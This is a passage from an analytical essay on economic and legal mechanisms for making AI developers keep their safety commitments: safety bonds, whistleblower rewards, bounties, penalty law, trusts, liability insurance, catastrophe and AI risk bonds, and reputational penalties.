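Victims are more likely to sue for a larger award, so q rises with x. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring legal costs, that the defendant pays the plaintiff $10 million and 60% of victims sue. The defendant then expects each accident to cost it $6 million. If the defendant's payment rises to $20 million and the victim's award falls until only 30% of victims sue, the defendant still expects to lose $6 million. It therefore takes just as much care, but there are half as many lawsuits to pay for. We can repeat this step, so the best payment in this model is the largest one the defendant can make.

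When the harm is small, the plaintiff's award should be less than the defendant's payment, because extra lawsuits cost more than they achieve. When the harm is very large, the award should exceed the payment, because the defendant is already paying all it can and only more lawsuits will make it more careful. But Polinsky and Che warn that an award larger than the payment gives people a reason to fabricate harm.

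Some American states had already separated the amount a defendant paid in punitive damages from the amount the plaintiff received. The plaintiff kept 67% in Colorado, 40% in Florida and 25% in certain Iowa cases, and the rest went to the state treasury or a public fund.

The forfeit in a safety bond has to be very large to offset the developer's gain, but an employee doesn't need $97 billion to come forward. The contract could pay her $50 million and send the rest to a treasury or fund that plays no part in bringing the claim.

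Such a wide gap between the developer's loss and the claimant's award creates other problems. Choi and Sanchirico (2002), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, consider how the stakes affect each side's effort in a case and reach a different conclusion from Polinsky and Che. A developer facing a $97 billion loss would spend far more on lawyers than a claimant hoping for $50 million, so the interest on the bond should pay for investigators as well as the adjudicator. Polinsky and Che also note that settlements can weaken deterrence if the defendant can dictate the terms, and an employee bargaining alone with a trillion-dollar company would find it hard to refuse them.

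### What whistleblower rewards have achieved

The United States has long paid private people to help enforce the law. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. According to the Department of Justice's *FCA Primer* (2011), the whistleblower generally receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case and 25–30% if it doesn't.

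The Act also deals with two of the dangers in the table. Whistleblowers can't settle without the government's consent, so a company can't simply pay them to drop the case. A court can reduce the award of a whistleblower who planned and initiated the fraud, which makes provoking a fraud to collect the award less attractive.

Congress strengthened these incentives in 1986. Whistleblowers filed 31 suits in fiscal year 1987 and 1,297 in fiscal year 2025, a record according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The department's *Fraud Statistics* attribute $61.0 billion in settlements and judgments since October 1986 to whistleblower suits, about 71% of the total. The whistleblowers received $10.0 billion. This is good evidence that rewards bring people forward, but weaker evidence that they reduce fraud, because federal spending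 also grew over those decades and there was more money to steal.

Critics say whistleblower rewards attract weak claims, which honest companies must pay lawyers to answer. The government has historically joined only about a quarter of the suits, and those it declined account for just 13% of the money from all such suits. But the government may decline a good case because it lacks staff. Declined cases brought in $2.3 billion in fiscal 2025, including a $1.6 billion judgment against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, although the company has appealed.

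Whistleblowers can also wait a long time for their reward. In fiscal 2025 they received $330 million, about 6% of that year's settlements and judgments in their suits. National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) calls this curious, given the usual minimum of 15%. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* partly explains the gap. Nobody has yet received a share of the two largest judgments in cases the government declined to join, because both are on appeal. An employee who risks her career by reporting an AI developer may need the money sooner. At 4% interest, a $97 billion escrow would earn enough in about five days to pay a $50 million reward.

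Courts still haven't settled whether the Constitution allows whistleblowers to sue for the government. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court reversed a ruling that these whistleblowers are improperly appointed federal officers. The court sent other constitutional objections back to the trial judge. A private bond could largely avoid this problem by having the escrow agent pay the reward under a contract, since the whistleblower wouldn't be suing for the government.

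### Hanson's bounty hunters

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using bounties to enforce almost all criminal law. Courts would punish nearly every crime with a fine, everyone would have to carry insurance against large fines, and bounty hunters would compete to prove who is guilty. The fines would give insurers a reason to prevent crime by monitoring their customers, and the size of the bounty would determine how hard the hunters look. Because so many people could claim a bounty, police officers could no longer protect one another by staying silent.

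Hanson's follow-up on Overcoming Bias, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, sets the fine at the social harm of one more crime, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. The formula for a developer's bond also divides by the chance of collection, but starts from the developer's gain instead of the harm.

Hanson's fine is normally larger than the bounty, so the hunter and the insurer may prefer a private deal. A developer and an employee with conclusive evidence against it would have the same incentive. Reporting would earn her $50 million and cost the developer $97 billion, so both would be better off if she sold her silence for any amount in between. Hanson points to several obstacles to such deals. Other hunters may have the same evidence, the seller may be recording the conversation, and she can always come back for more. He would still ban these deals where the fine is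 much larger than the bounty, and would also ban most contact between hunters and insurers.

Under that ban, a hunter who sees a crime coming can't sell the insurer a warning, and may prefer to let the crime happen and collect the bounty. An employee who learned that her company was about to skip a safety test could likewise earn more by keeping quiet until the model was released. The bond should therefore pay at least as much for a warning that stops an unsafe release as for evidence of one that has already happened.

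*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, an online post from 2022, applies Hanson's idea to AI development. In its example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and gives the money to whoever turned them in. The more colleagues someone has, the greater the risk that one of them will report the whole group. Insurers would also charge more to people with a history of buying AI chips. The post is labelled "Hare-brained scheme", and it acknowledges that people who turn themselves in would pay the fine to themselves. A developer could exploit the same loophole by having a friendly employee claim the bounty, but if the reward were only $50 million, the developer would still lose almost all of its $97 billion.

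The argument about colleagues is useful even for a much narrower promise. Suppose 30 employees know that a developer skipped a test, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 60% chance that at least one will report it. A reward that raised each person's chance to 10% would raise that to 96%. If p was 50% before the reward, it would rise to about 80%, and the bond could fall from $97 billion to about $60 billion. Colleagues influence one another, so the true effect could be smaller. But the developer would struggle to buy the silence of 30 people, because any of them could take the money and report the skipped test anyway.

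### The rule against penalties

American courts refuse to enforce penalties, which could defeat an unsecured promise to pay and can also limit what a recipient collects from a bond. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, applies the rule to bonds in section 356. Whether the sum is reasonable or a penalty depends on the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. If it is a penalty, the holder can't enforce the part that exceeds the loss from the breach.

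This works reasonably well when the person who received the promise is the one harmed by the breach, but a safety promise mainly protects strangers. If the developer gave its bond to a large customer, and an unsafe release cost that customer $5 million, a court could limit its recovery to $5 million of the $97 billion. If a charity held the bond instead, it might recover nothing because it had suffered no loss.

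English law is more flexible. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether a clause imposed a burden "out of all proportion" to the other party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. The seller of an advertising business had agreed to give up later instalments of the price if he competed with the buyer, and the court upheld the clause even though the amount didn't depend on the buyer's loss. In a companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park. The company managing the car park had lost nothing directly, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for other drivers.

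A body set up to reduce the risks of AI could argue that it has a similar interest in preventing an unsafe release. However, $97 billion is far more than £85, and no court appears to have ruled on a bond like this. The developer and the recipient could choose English law, but an American court might refuse to apply it if the result offended local public policy, so it would help to keep the money in London.

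The UK court also limited the penalty rule to the consequences of breaking a contract. A developer could therefore agree to pay a fee if it released an uncertified model, without promising not to release one. American courts sometimes enforce such arrangements, provided the payer has a real choice and the fee is a genuine price for it. A fee designed to make the release unprofitable would be hard to defend on that basis. It might also lead managers to think that releasing an unsafe model is acceptable as long as the company pays.

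### Bonds required by law, and trusts

Bail is an example of a bond that is exempt from the penalty rule because a law requires it. If a defendant fails to appear in court, the state can claim the full bond without proving any loss, although a judge may reduce the amount.

In the United States, a bond required by law might face a constitutional challenge. The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, and in 1998 the Supreme Court held that the ban covers punitive forfeitures grossly disproportionate to the offense. The Court hasn't settled whether the ban protects corporations, but a developer that lost $97 billion over a model that hurt nobody would very likely challenge the forfeiture on this ground.

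In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines doesn't apply to punitive damages in a private lawsuit if the government neither brought the case nor receives a share. A forfeit paid to a private fund might therefore be safer from a challenge under the ban than one paid to the treasury, though a court could still treat it as a fine because a statute required it.

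A developer that didn't want to wait for legislation could put the money in a trust. The trustee would return it on a fixed date unless the adjudicator certified a breach, in which case the trustee would spend it on a stated charitable purpose. The charity wouldn't have to sue for damages, because the trustee would be following the terms on which it received the money. A trust is probably less vulnerable to the penalty rule than an ordinary contract, but a court could look past the form and still treat the forfeit as a penalty.

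A charitable trust might also make the promise harder to undo. The founder and adult beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can generally agree to end it. A charitable trust has no group of beneficiaries who can give that consent, and a state attorney general usually represents the public. But attorneys general can compromise. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions with OpenAI, which a charity controls, and then allowed it to restructure its business. The trust's terms should therefore require payment whenever the adjudicator certifies a breach, and give neither the trustee nor the charity the power to accept less.

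## Insurance and catastrophe bonds tied to safety practice

An insurer can penalise a developer without collecting a forfeit. Its own money is also at risk, so it has a reason to check what the developer is doing.

### How cover becomes a stake

Insurance becomes a stake when the insurer makes a safety practice a condition of the policy. The contract might require the developer to keep its safety framework at least as demanding as it was when the policy began, and to tell the insurer before changing it. If the developer weakens the framework, the insurer can charge more, cancel the cover or refuse later claims.

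Insurers already enforce conditions like this. In 2022, Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber insurance policy after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code sent to a phone, but Travelers found that it used the check only on its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

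An insurer's refusal to pay a claim costs a developer money only if the developer's model causes harm. Refusal can also leave victims unpaid, so a law that made cover compulsory might force the insurer to pay them anyway. The insurer can raise premiums or cancel the policy without waiting for harm, as soon as the developer changes its safety practice.

Losing cover can save a large company money. Suppose a developer pays 10% a year for $2 billion of cover, or $200 million, and has a 2% chance each year of needing all of it. Its expected claims are $40 million a year, so going without insurance would save it an average of $160 million a year. Smaller companies accept that cost because a big loss could ruin them, but a developer with more than $100 billion in cash can survive a $2 billion loss. The threat of cancellation therefore constrains such a developer only if operating without cover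 is illegal or drives customers away.

A legal requirement to carry insurance could create a very large stake. If Anthropic had lost its cover and had to stop selling for three months, it would have lost about $17 billion in sales at its third-quarter rate. That is still far below the $97 billion bond in the earlier example, which equals about 17 months of sales at that rate. The developer could also look for a more lenient insurer, and a government might be reluctant to close a major AI company over an insurer's withdrawal.

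Customers can apply similar pressure. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large businesses, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards and audits for AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Their example suggests the pressure is weaker on big companies. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its AI tools against copyright claims, and OpenAI and Adobe soon made similar promises. Smaller vendors had to buy insurance to make their promises as believable.

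### What cover developers have

Developers carry ordinary business insurance. According to Trout, the relevant policies cover faulty technology services, injury and property damage, and sometimes security failures. Brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most AI failures seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. Few policies mention AI, so insurers could dispute a claim, but courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favor.

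Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit the payment for any one claim.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of liability policy. These exclusions could eventually improve safety, because a developer that loses its automatic cover may have to buy a separate policy with safety conditions. Until then, they give insurers less reason to care how developers behave.

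Citing unnamed sources, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One source said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than three days of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, and that OpenAI had discussed forming a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the limits of its cover.

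No insurer appears to have publicly made a frontier AI developer's coverage depend on whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. A developer can therefore weaken its framework without any known effect on its insurance.

### Whether insurers make good regulators

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers already do much of a regulator's work. As Trout explains their case, an insurer has to judge which precautions are worthwhile and, when a customer makes a claim, investigate what happened. It can inspect customers, reward careful ones with lower premiums, or refuse to cover careless ones. American car insurers tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

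Another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, wrote a more skeptical article with Daniel Schwarcz in 2022. They argue that competition discourages insurers from paying for safety. If an insurer spends money making a factory safer, a rival can win the factory's business with a lower premium. Insurers may also worry about being liable for safety advice that proves wrong. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and that specialised ones can be quite good at it.

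An insurer loses money when a customer is held liable, but a customer can cause harm without being held liable. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers had helped companies reduce their liability while making future harm more likely, by hiring lawyers who hid damaging information. A company can often withhold a report on an attack from a court if its lawyers directed the investigation. But if it also keeps the report from its engineers, they may not learn how to prevent another attack.

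An AI developer's insurer might prefer a vague safety framework to a precise one, because victims could use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. The insurer might also discourage tests that could produce embarrassing results. Trout therefore favors strict liability, which makes the developer pay even if it took care. The developer would then gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness, although it could still argue that its model hadn't caused the harm.

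The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews suggest that cover for small, frequent pollution can make companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm. A catastrophic AI accident is closer to an oil spill than to small, frequent pollution, but insurers know much more about oil tanks than about new AI models.

### When insurance reduces harm

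In his 2025 framework, Trout first looks for reasons companies would take too little care without insurance, since an insurer can't add much if they already take enough. He then asks whether the insurer would improve safety enough to outweigh moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Otherwise, insurance doesn't reduce harm overall.

Suppose the law caps liability at $20 billion in the earlier example of an accident that would cause $100 billion of harm, and the costs of care stay the same. The table shows what the two companies would do, depending on how an insurer covers the full $20 billion.

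| Arrangement | Company with $20 billion | Company with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Moderate care, 1% chance of an accident | No care, 4% |
| Compulsory cover at a flat premium | No care, 4% | No care, 4% |
| Compulsory cover, with a premium that matches the risk | Moderate care, 1% | Moderate care, 1% |
| Compulsory cover that requires thorough care | Thorough care, 0.2% | Thorough care, 0.2% |

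A flat premium makes the richer company four times as likely to have an accident. A premium that matches the risk makes the poorer company safer, because it has to pay in advance for damage it could otherwise have left unpaid. But the same premium gives the richer company no more reason to take care than it had without insurance. The risk of an accident only falls to 0.2% if the insurer insists on thorough care. The insurer might do so because one $20 billion claim could ruin it, even if its premiums covered the expected cost.

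This distinction matters for the leading AI developers because Trout is more concerned about competition among them than about limited assets. Customers notice frequent failures, such as false answers, so a developer that fixes them can win business. Few customers will pay more for a slightly lower chance of a rare catastrophe.

Basic safety research has a related weakness, since rivals can copy the results without paying for them. A disaster at one developer could also damage the whole industry's reputation, but that developer would bear only part of the harm. Trout also thinks the people who win a race to build powerful AI may be those who most underestimate its dangers. These are plausible reasons to expect developers to take too little care, though he doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects.

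An insurer covering several developers wouldn't care which of them won. It could spread the cost of safety research across all of them and refuse to cover any that fell below its standard. Insurers also have to plan for rare disasters, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the year. Trout expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety this way, but not to find the ideal one.

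Insurers have a mixed record with unfamiliar risks. Trout finds that they have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, and cyber insurance also appears to be doing fine overall. But they were badly unprepared for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long business closures during Covid-19. They cope much better when they know what kind of disaster to look for, even if they don't know how likely it is. Frontier AI could well produce disasters that neither the insurer nor the developer has thought of.

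An insurer's effort also depends on the size of the policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers normally like to enter a new market with small policies and learn from the claims, but they can't afford to do that if the first claim might be for billions of dollars, so they have more reason to study beforehand how an accident could happen.

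### The nuclear precedent

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, tying the limit to the insurance available. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed a similar system for frontier AI.

His proposal would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. Liability would be strict, and it would be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer and not, for example, from a business using its model. Insurers could then commit more money to the developer's policy, because they wouldn't also have to cover everyone else who might be sued over the same accident.

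Finally, the law would cap the developer's liability to keep premiums affordable. This favors developers less than it may seem, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Trout would set the cap well above that amount and require insurance. He doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

American Nuclear Insurers, which provides liability cover for American reactors, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants. It adjusts each plant's premium using an engineering score from the inspections. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice.

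When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The mutual insures only members of the institute, so a plant owner that left to avoid inspections would lose its cover. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer couldn't get around a safety standard by editing its own framework, because an outside body would control the standard.

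Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, though, because a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while an AI developer may release several models in a year. Insurers may also struggle to define the accidents they cover, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". It also describes Europe's Paris Convention on nuclear liability, which combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states collectively. The total of €1.5 billion would cover only a small fraction of the $100 billion accident in the example.

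American lawmakers also had a stronger bargaining position in 1957. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors until the government limited their liability, so lawmakers could require them to buy insurance in return. AI developers already build and sell models without such a limit, so they have less reason to accept a similar bargain. Lawmakers would probably have to impose the insurance on them.

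### A narrow mandate

Trout argues that an insurance requirement would achieve little if it were badly designed, for example if lawmakers required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes if they could, and compete for customers before they understood the risk. The largest developers would use pure captives, which insure only the companies that own them. A captive has little reason to confront its owner, and any premium it charges stays within the corporate group.

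He recommends a requirement with these features:

- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It covers specified catastrophes, including ones that insurers normally exclude.
- It requires at least about $2 billion of cover.
- It bans pure captives and accepts only insurers with a strong financial rating.

Insurers might not offer this voluntarily. From his conversations with them, Trout expects a few would provide several hundred million dollars of cover at 6–10% a year, but the market would probably fail much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, which could borrow its members' engineers and return any surplus to the members. If developers refused, the government could threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

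Trout works for AIUC, the AI insurance company, and AI insurers could benefit from a requirement like this. He reports that AIUC did not fund the paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research.

The proposed $2 billion in cover is enough to get an insurer's attention, but the premium would do little to deter a large developer. At 10% a year, the cover would cost $200 million, little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic. Nearly all of the deterrent would come from the developer needing insurance to stay in business, so the law would have to specify what happens when the insurer withdraws. If the developer could keep operating for a year while it appealed, it might have time to release the model it wanted to.

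A mutual would also have very few members. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million, which gives them some reason to watch one another, but not a very strong one. The members would also own the insurer that was supposed to restrain them. They might all prefer a low standard, or use a strict one to hold back a smaller rival. An independent board should therefore set the standard and decide when a developer has failed to meet it.

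### AI catastrophe bonds

Investors could cover AI risks that insurers won't. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a commentary by Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers, proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. The developer makes regular payments to the investors, much like insurance premiums. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the entity uses some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. If the bond's term ends without a catastrophe, the investors get their money back.

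Investors want to earn more than they expect to lose. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral each year and adds a reward for risk of four to six times that loss. Existing catastrophe bonds suggest a multiple of roughly two to five, but investors would probably want more for such an unfamiliar risk. The annual cost to the developer is therefore

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%, up to 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

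The commentary supposes that five developers each pay $10 million a year, making $50 million in total. Dividing by the annual cost gives the collateral this would support:

$50 million ÷ 14% = about $357 million

$50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million

AI Frontiers estimates a market of $350–500 million and suggests that it could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would be only 4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. At a yearly rate of 10–14%, that much cover would cost the developers $500–700 million a year together, which they could afford if they wanted it or the law required it.

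After a catastrophe, the bond's investors lose the collateral, not the developer. Because a catastrophe bond pays for damage the developer might otherwise have had to pay for, it may even weaken the developer's incentive to take care, which a safety bond is meant to strengthen.

The proposal would link each developer's payments to a Catastrophic Risk Index to discourage carelessness. Independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse scores would pay more. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have already built some of the tests the index would need. If a developer weakened its safety framework, its score could worsen and its payments rise before anything went wrong.

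The extra cost would be small. A developer paying $10 million a year at a 10% rate has $100 million of cover. If a worse score raised its rate to 14%, it would pay another $4 million a year. If five developers equally shared a market with $5 billion of cover, the same change would cost each one $40 million a year. That might persuade a developer not to skip a round of tests to save $20 million, but it would do almost nothing to deter a release worth $48 billion.

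Lawmakers could strengthen the incentive by making the developer provide part of the collateral and lose that part first, so that its own money is at risk if its model causes a catastrophe. But a catastrophe bond can't pay out whenever a developer breaks its promise, because few investors would buy a bond if the developer could choose to make them lose their money. For the same reason, a developer that posts its own safety bond must not be allowed to insure itself against forfeiting it.

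Investors also have reason to hesitate because a serious AI disaster would probably bring down the price of AI shares, so they could lose money on the bond and their other investments at the same time. They could offset this risk by betting against technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that a lack of buyers at a plausible price could mean AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't want to lose money on the bonds during a market crash or didn't trust the definition of a catastrophe.

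### AI risk bonds

A similar proposal from 2026 would use "AI risk bonds" to cover harm from current systems, such as serious false answers or a system exploiting a loophole in its instructions. Investors' money would again pay the victims. The main difference is that each developer would define the event that triggers its own bond. Independent auditors would assess both the developer's safety practices and its definition, and investors would demand a higher return if they were worried about either.

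The proposal includes a mathematical model of that return. An investor can choose a safe asset that pays back r for each dollar invested, or an AI risk bond that pays back R unless the trigger event occurs, in which case the investor loses everything. If q is the chance of the event and a measures how much the investor dislikes risk, the two choices are equally attractive when

(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

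Investors require a higher return on a catastrophe bond when they are more likely to lose their money. Suppose, for simplicity, that an investor cares only about the average return and can earn 4% safely. The bond then has to pay about 6.1% if there is a 2% chance of losing everything, and about 8.3% if there is a 4% chance. A developer can therefore lower its costs by making harm less likely. If its system's expected effects are good, it can also lower them by disclosing more about the system, because investors will then worry less about a very bad outcome.

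Under the same model, a developer that writes its own trigger can make its bond cheaper without making its AI system any safer. A trigger that covers only the most extreme harm has a lower q, so investors will accept a lower return, but the bond will almost never pay the victims. The proposal relies on investors to penalise a trigger that is too narrow, but they have no reason to object to one that makes their money safer. A regulator or another body acting for the public would have to set the trigger, so that a lower price reflected safer AI and not weaker cover.

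## How reputation works as a bond, and when firms lose by breaking their word

Customers can penalise a developer that breaks its word by buying from someone else, which requires no insurer, adjudicator or escrow agent. No court can strike this penalty down as excessive, and the developer can't easily pay millions of buyers to waive it. Whether the threat is large enough to keep the developer to its word depends on how much it earns from being trusted, and on whether its customers mind when it breaks this kind of promise.

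### Why trusted sellers charge more

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that managers care only about money, and that if a firm cheats one buyer, all the others find out and refuse to buy anything from it whose quality they can't check in advance.

Suppose a quiet motor costs $80 to make, including a normal return on investment, and a noisy one costs $60. Each customer buys one motor a year and can't tell the two apart until the motor is running. Competition pushes the price of a quiet motor down to $80. An honest firm then earns nothing beyond that return, so it loses nothing if its customers leave. A firm that passes off a noisy motor as a quiet one makes an extra $20, so every firm would cheat. Buyers expect this and won't pay more than $60, so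 nobody makes quiet motors.

At a price of $83, an honest firm makes an extra $3 a year from each customer. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $30 today. Cheating would bring in a one-time $23, so the firm stays honest. Klein and Leffler compare the extra $3 to "protection money" that buyers pay to get what they were promised.

Rivals can't win these customers by charging $80, because buyers would assume an $80 motor is noisy. Instead, they compete by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending is the firm's brand-name capital, and it works as a hostage because the firm loses it by cheating.

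Equipment and long-term supply contracts can serve the same purpose if the firm can't get its money back. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing power, might reassure its customers because the company would struggle to pay for them if those customers left. The commitments would be less reassuring if Anthropic could pass the capacity on to another developer.

### How much a developer would have to lose

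Let m be the yearly profit a developer would lose if it broke its promise, and r the discount rate. If the loss is certain and permanent, reputation alone deters the breach when

m/r ≥ G

For the earlier gain from breach (G) of $48 billion and a discount rate of 10%,

m ≥ 10% × $48 billion = $4.8 billion a year, forever

If half of each dollar of lost sales would have been profit (an invented figure), the developer would have to lose $9.6 billion in sales a year, about a seventh of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Customers could plausibly cause a loss that large if enough of them cared, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

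| Assumption | Yearly profit that must be at risk |
|---|---|
| Customers always find out and never come back | $4.8 billion |
| The lost profit would have grown by 5% a year | $2.4 billion in the first year |
| Customers find out half the time | $9.6 billion |
| The business has a 10% chance of ending each year | $9.6 billion |
| Customers come back after five years | $12.7 billion |
| Customers find out half the time, and the business has a 10% chance of ending each year | $19.2 billion |

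Customers can't react to a breach they never hear about, such as a developer's secret internal use of a failed model. Those who do find out need a better alternative. A business that has built its software around one developer's model would have to pay to switch, and switching achieves little if the other developers have dropped the same promise or never made it.

Growth makes reputation more valuable. Klein and Leffler note that a firm whose customers expect it to grow needs a smaller price premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose. This is a reason to trust AI developers, whose sales have been growing very quickly.

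A firm that expects to stop needing its customers is much harder to trust. If everyone knows when a firm will close, it will cheat in its last year because it has no later sales to protect. Buyers foresee this and pay only for low quality that year. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so no price premium can keep it honest. Klein and Leffler point out that trust can survive if nobody knows the closing date.

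A developer that believes it is about to build AI so powerful that it will no longer need today's customers may see itself as being like a firm in its last year of business. Concern for its reputation would then restrain it least at the release that matters most, and a pledge of shares would fail in the same case. As long as its managers are unsure when such AI will arrive, they still have some reason to protect the company's reputation.

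### When the victims are investors or customers

Economists estimate reputational losses with event studies, measuring how much further a company's shares fall than the market on the day bad news comes out. They then subtract fines and other direct costs and attribute the rest to reputation, meaning the profits investors expect the company to lose because others will deal with it on worse terms.

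Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American enforcement actions from 1978 to 2002 over false accounts. They added up each firm's unusual share price movements on days when news of its case emerged. The 384 firms with enough data lost an average of 38% of their value.

About a quarter of that loss corrected a price that the false accounts had inflated, and 8.8% reflected fines and lawsuits. The remaining two-thirds came from damage to the firms' reputations. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The losses were larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten understandings that the parties don't enforce in court.

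The method counts anything the researchers failed to subtract as reputation. For example, investors who learn that the accounts are false may also conclude that the managers are incompetent and mark the shares down for that. Another difficulty in American cases is that the news comes out in pieces over several years.

Reputational losses were easier to isolate in Britain. Between 2001 and 2011, its financial regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine, and investors there hardly ever sued, so almost all the news came in a single announcement. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found that reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine. These losses occurred only when the firm had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims didn't trade with the firm, as in money laundering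 cases, the fine had no effect on the share price.

They also found smaller reputational losses at larger firms, which they had expected because investors already know more about a large company and so learn less from one announcement. This weakens the case for relying on reputation to restrain a developer worth more than $1 trillion.

Published studies probably exaggerate the typical penalty. De Batz and Kočenda (2023), in *Financial Crime and Punishment*, combined 480 estimates from 111 studies covering 17 countries. On average, share prices fell 4.8% in the days around news of a financial crime. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish large falls than small ones, and correcting for this reduces the average to 2.1%.

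The correction suggests that losses after accounting fraud are a poor guide to losses after ordinary misconduct. It doesn't mean that the 38% loss should be halved, because these estimates cover many less serious offenses and usually only one announcement per case. If a developer lost 2.1% of its value when caught, that would offset less than half the gain from a breach that protected 5%.

The chance of being caught matters just as much. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly estimated it at about 40% by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of firms that corrected their accounts. De Batz and Kočenda cite research estimating that regulators catch and punish only 3.5% of American financial misstatements. A firm that inflates its value by a dollar expects to lose about $1.24 in penalties and reputation if the chance is 40%, but only 11 cents if it is 3.5%.

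### When the victims are strangers

The pattern for pollution is very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluting companies lost value when news of a violation came out, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Fines, damages and clean-up orders therefore accounted for most of the punishment, and loss of reputation for very little.

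*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, 148 of which had documented fines. The first report of an allegation cut the company's share price by an average of 1.69%. In the cases with penalty data, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value but its shares lost only 0.62%, so none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared to be reputational, but that result could easily have been due to chance.

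Other studies have found similar results. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* examined 73 incidents at power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992 and found no significant overall market reaction. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the 2005 result and repeated the analysis with more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value.

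An earlier version of the pollution research, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), also found no significant relation between legal penalties and company size. A penalty that hurts a small company may therefore matter very little to a very large one.

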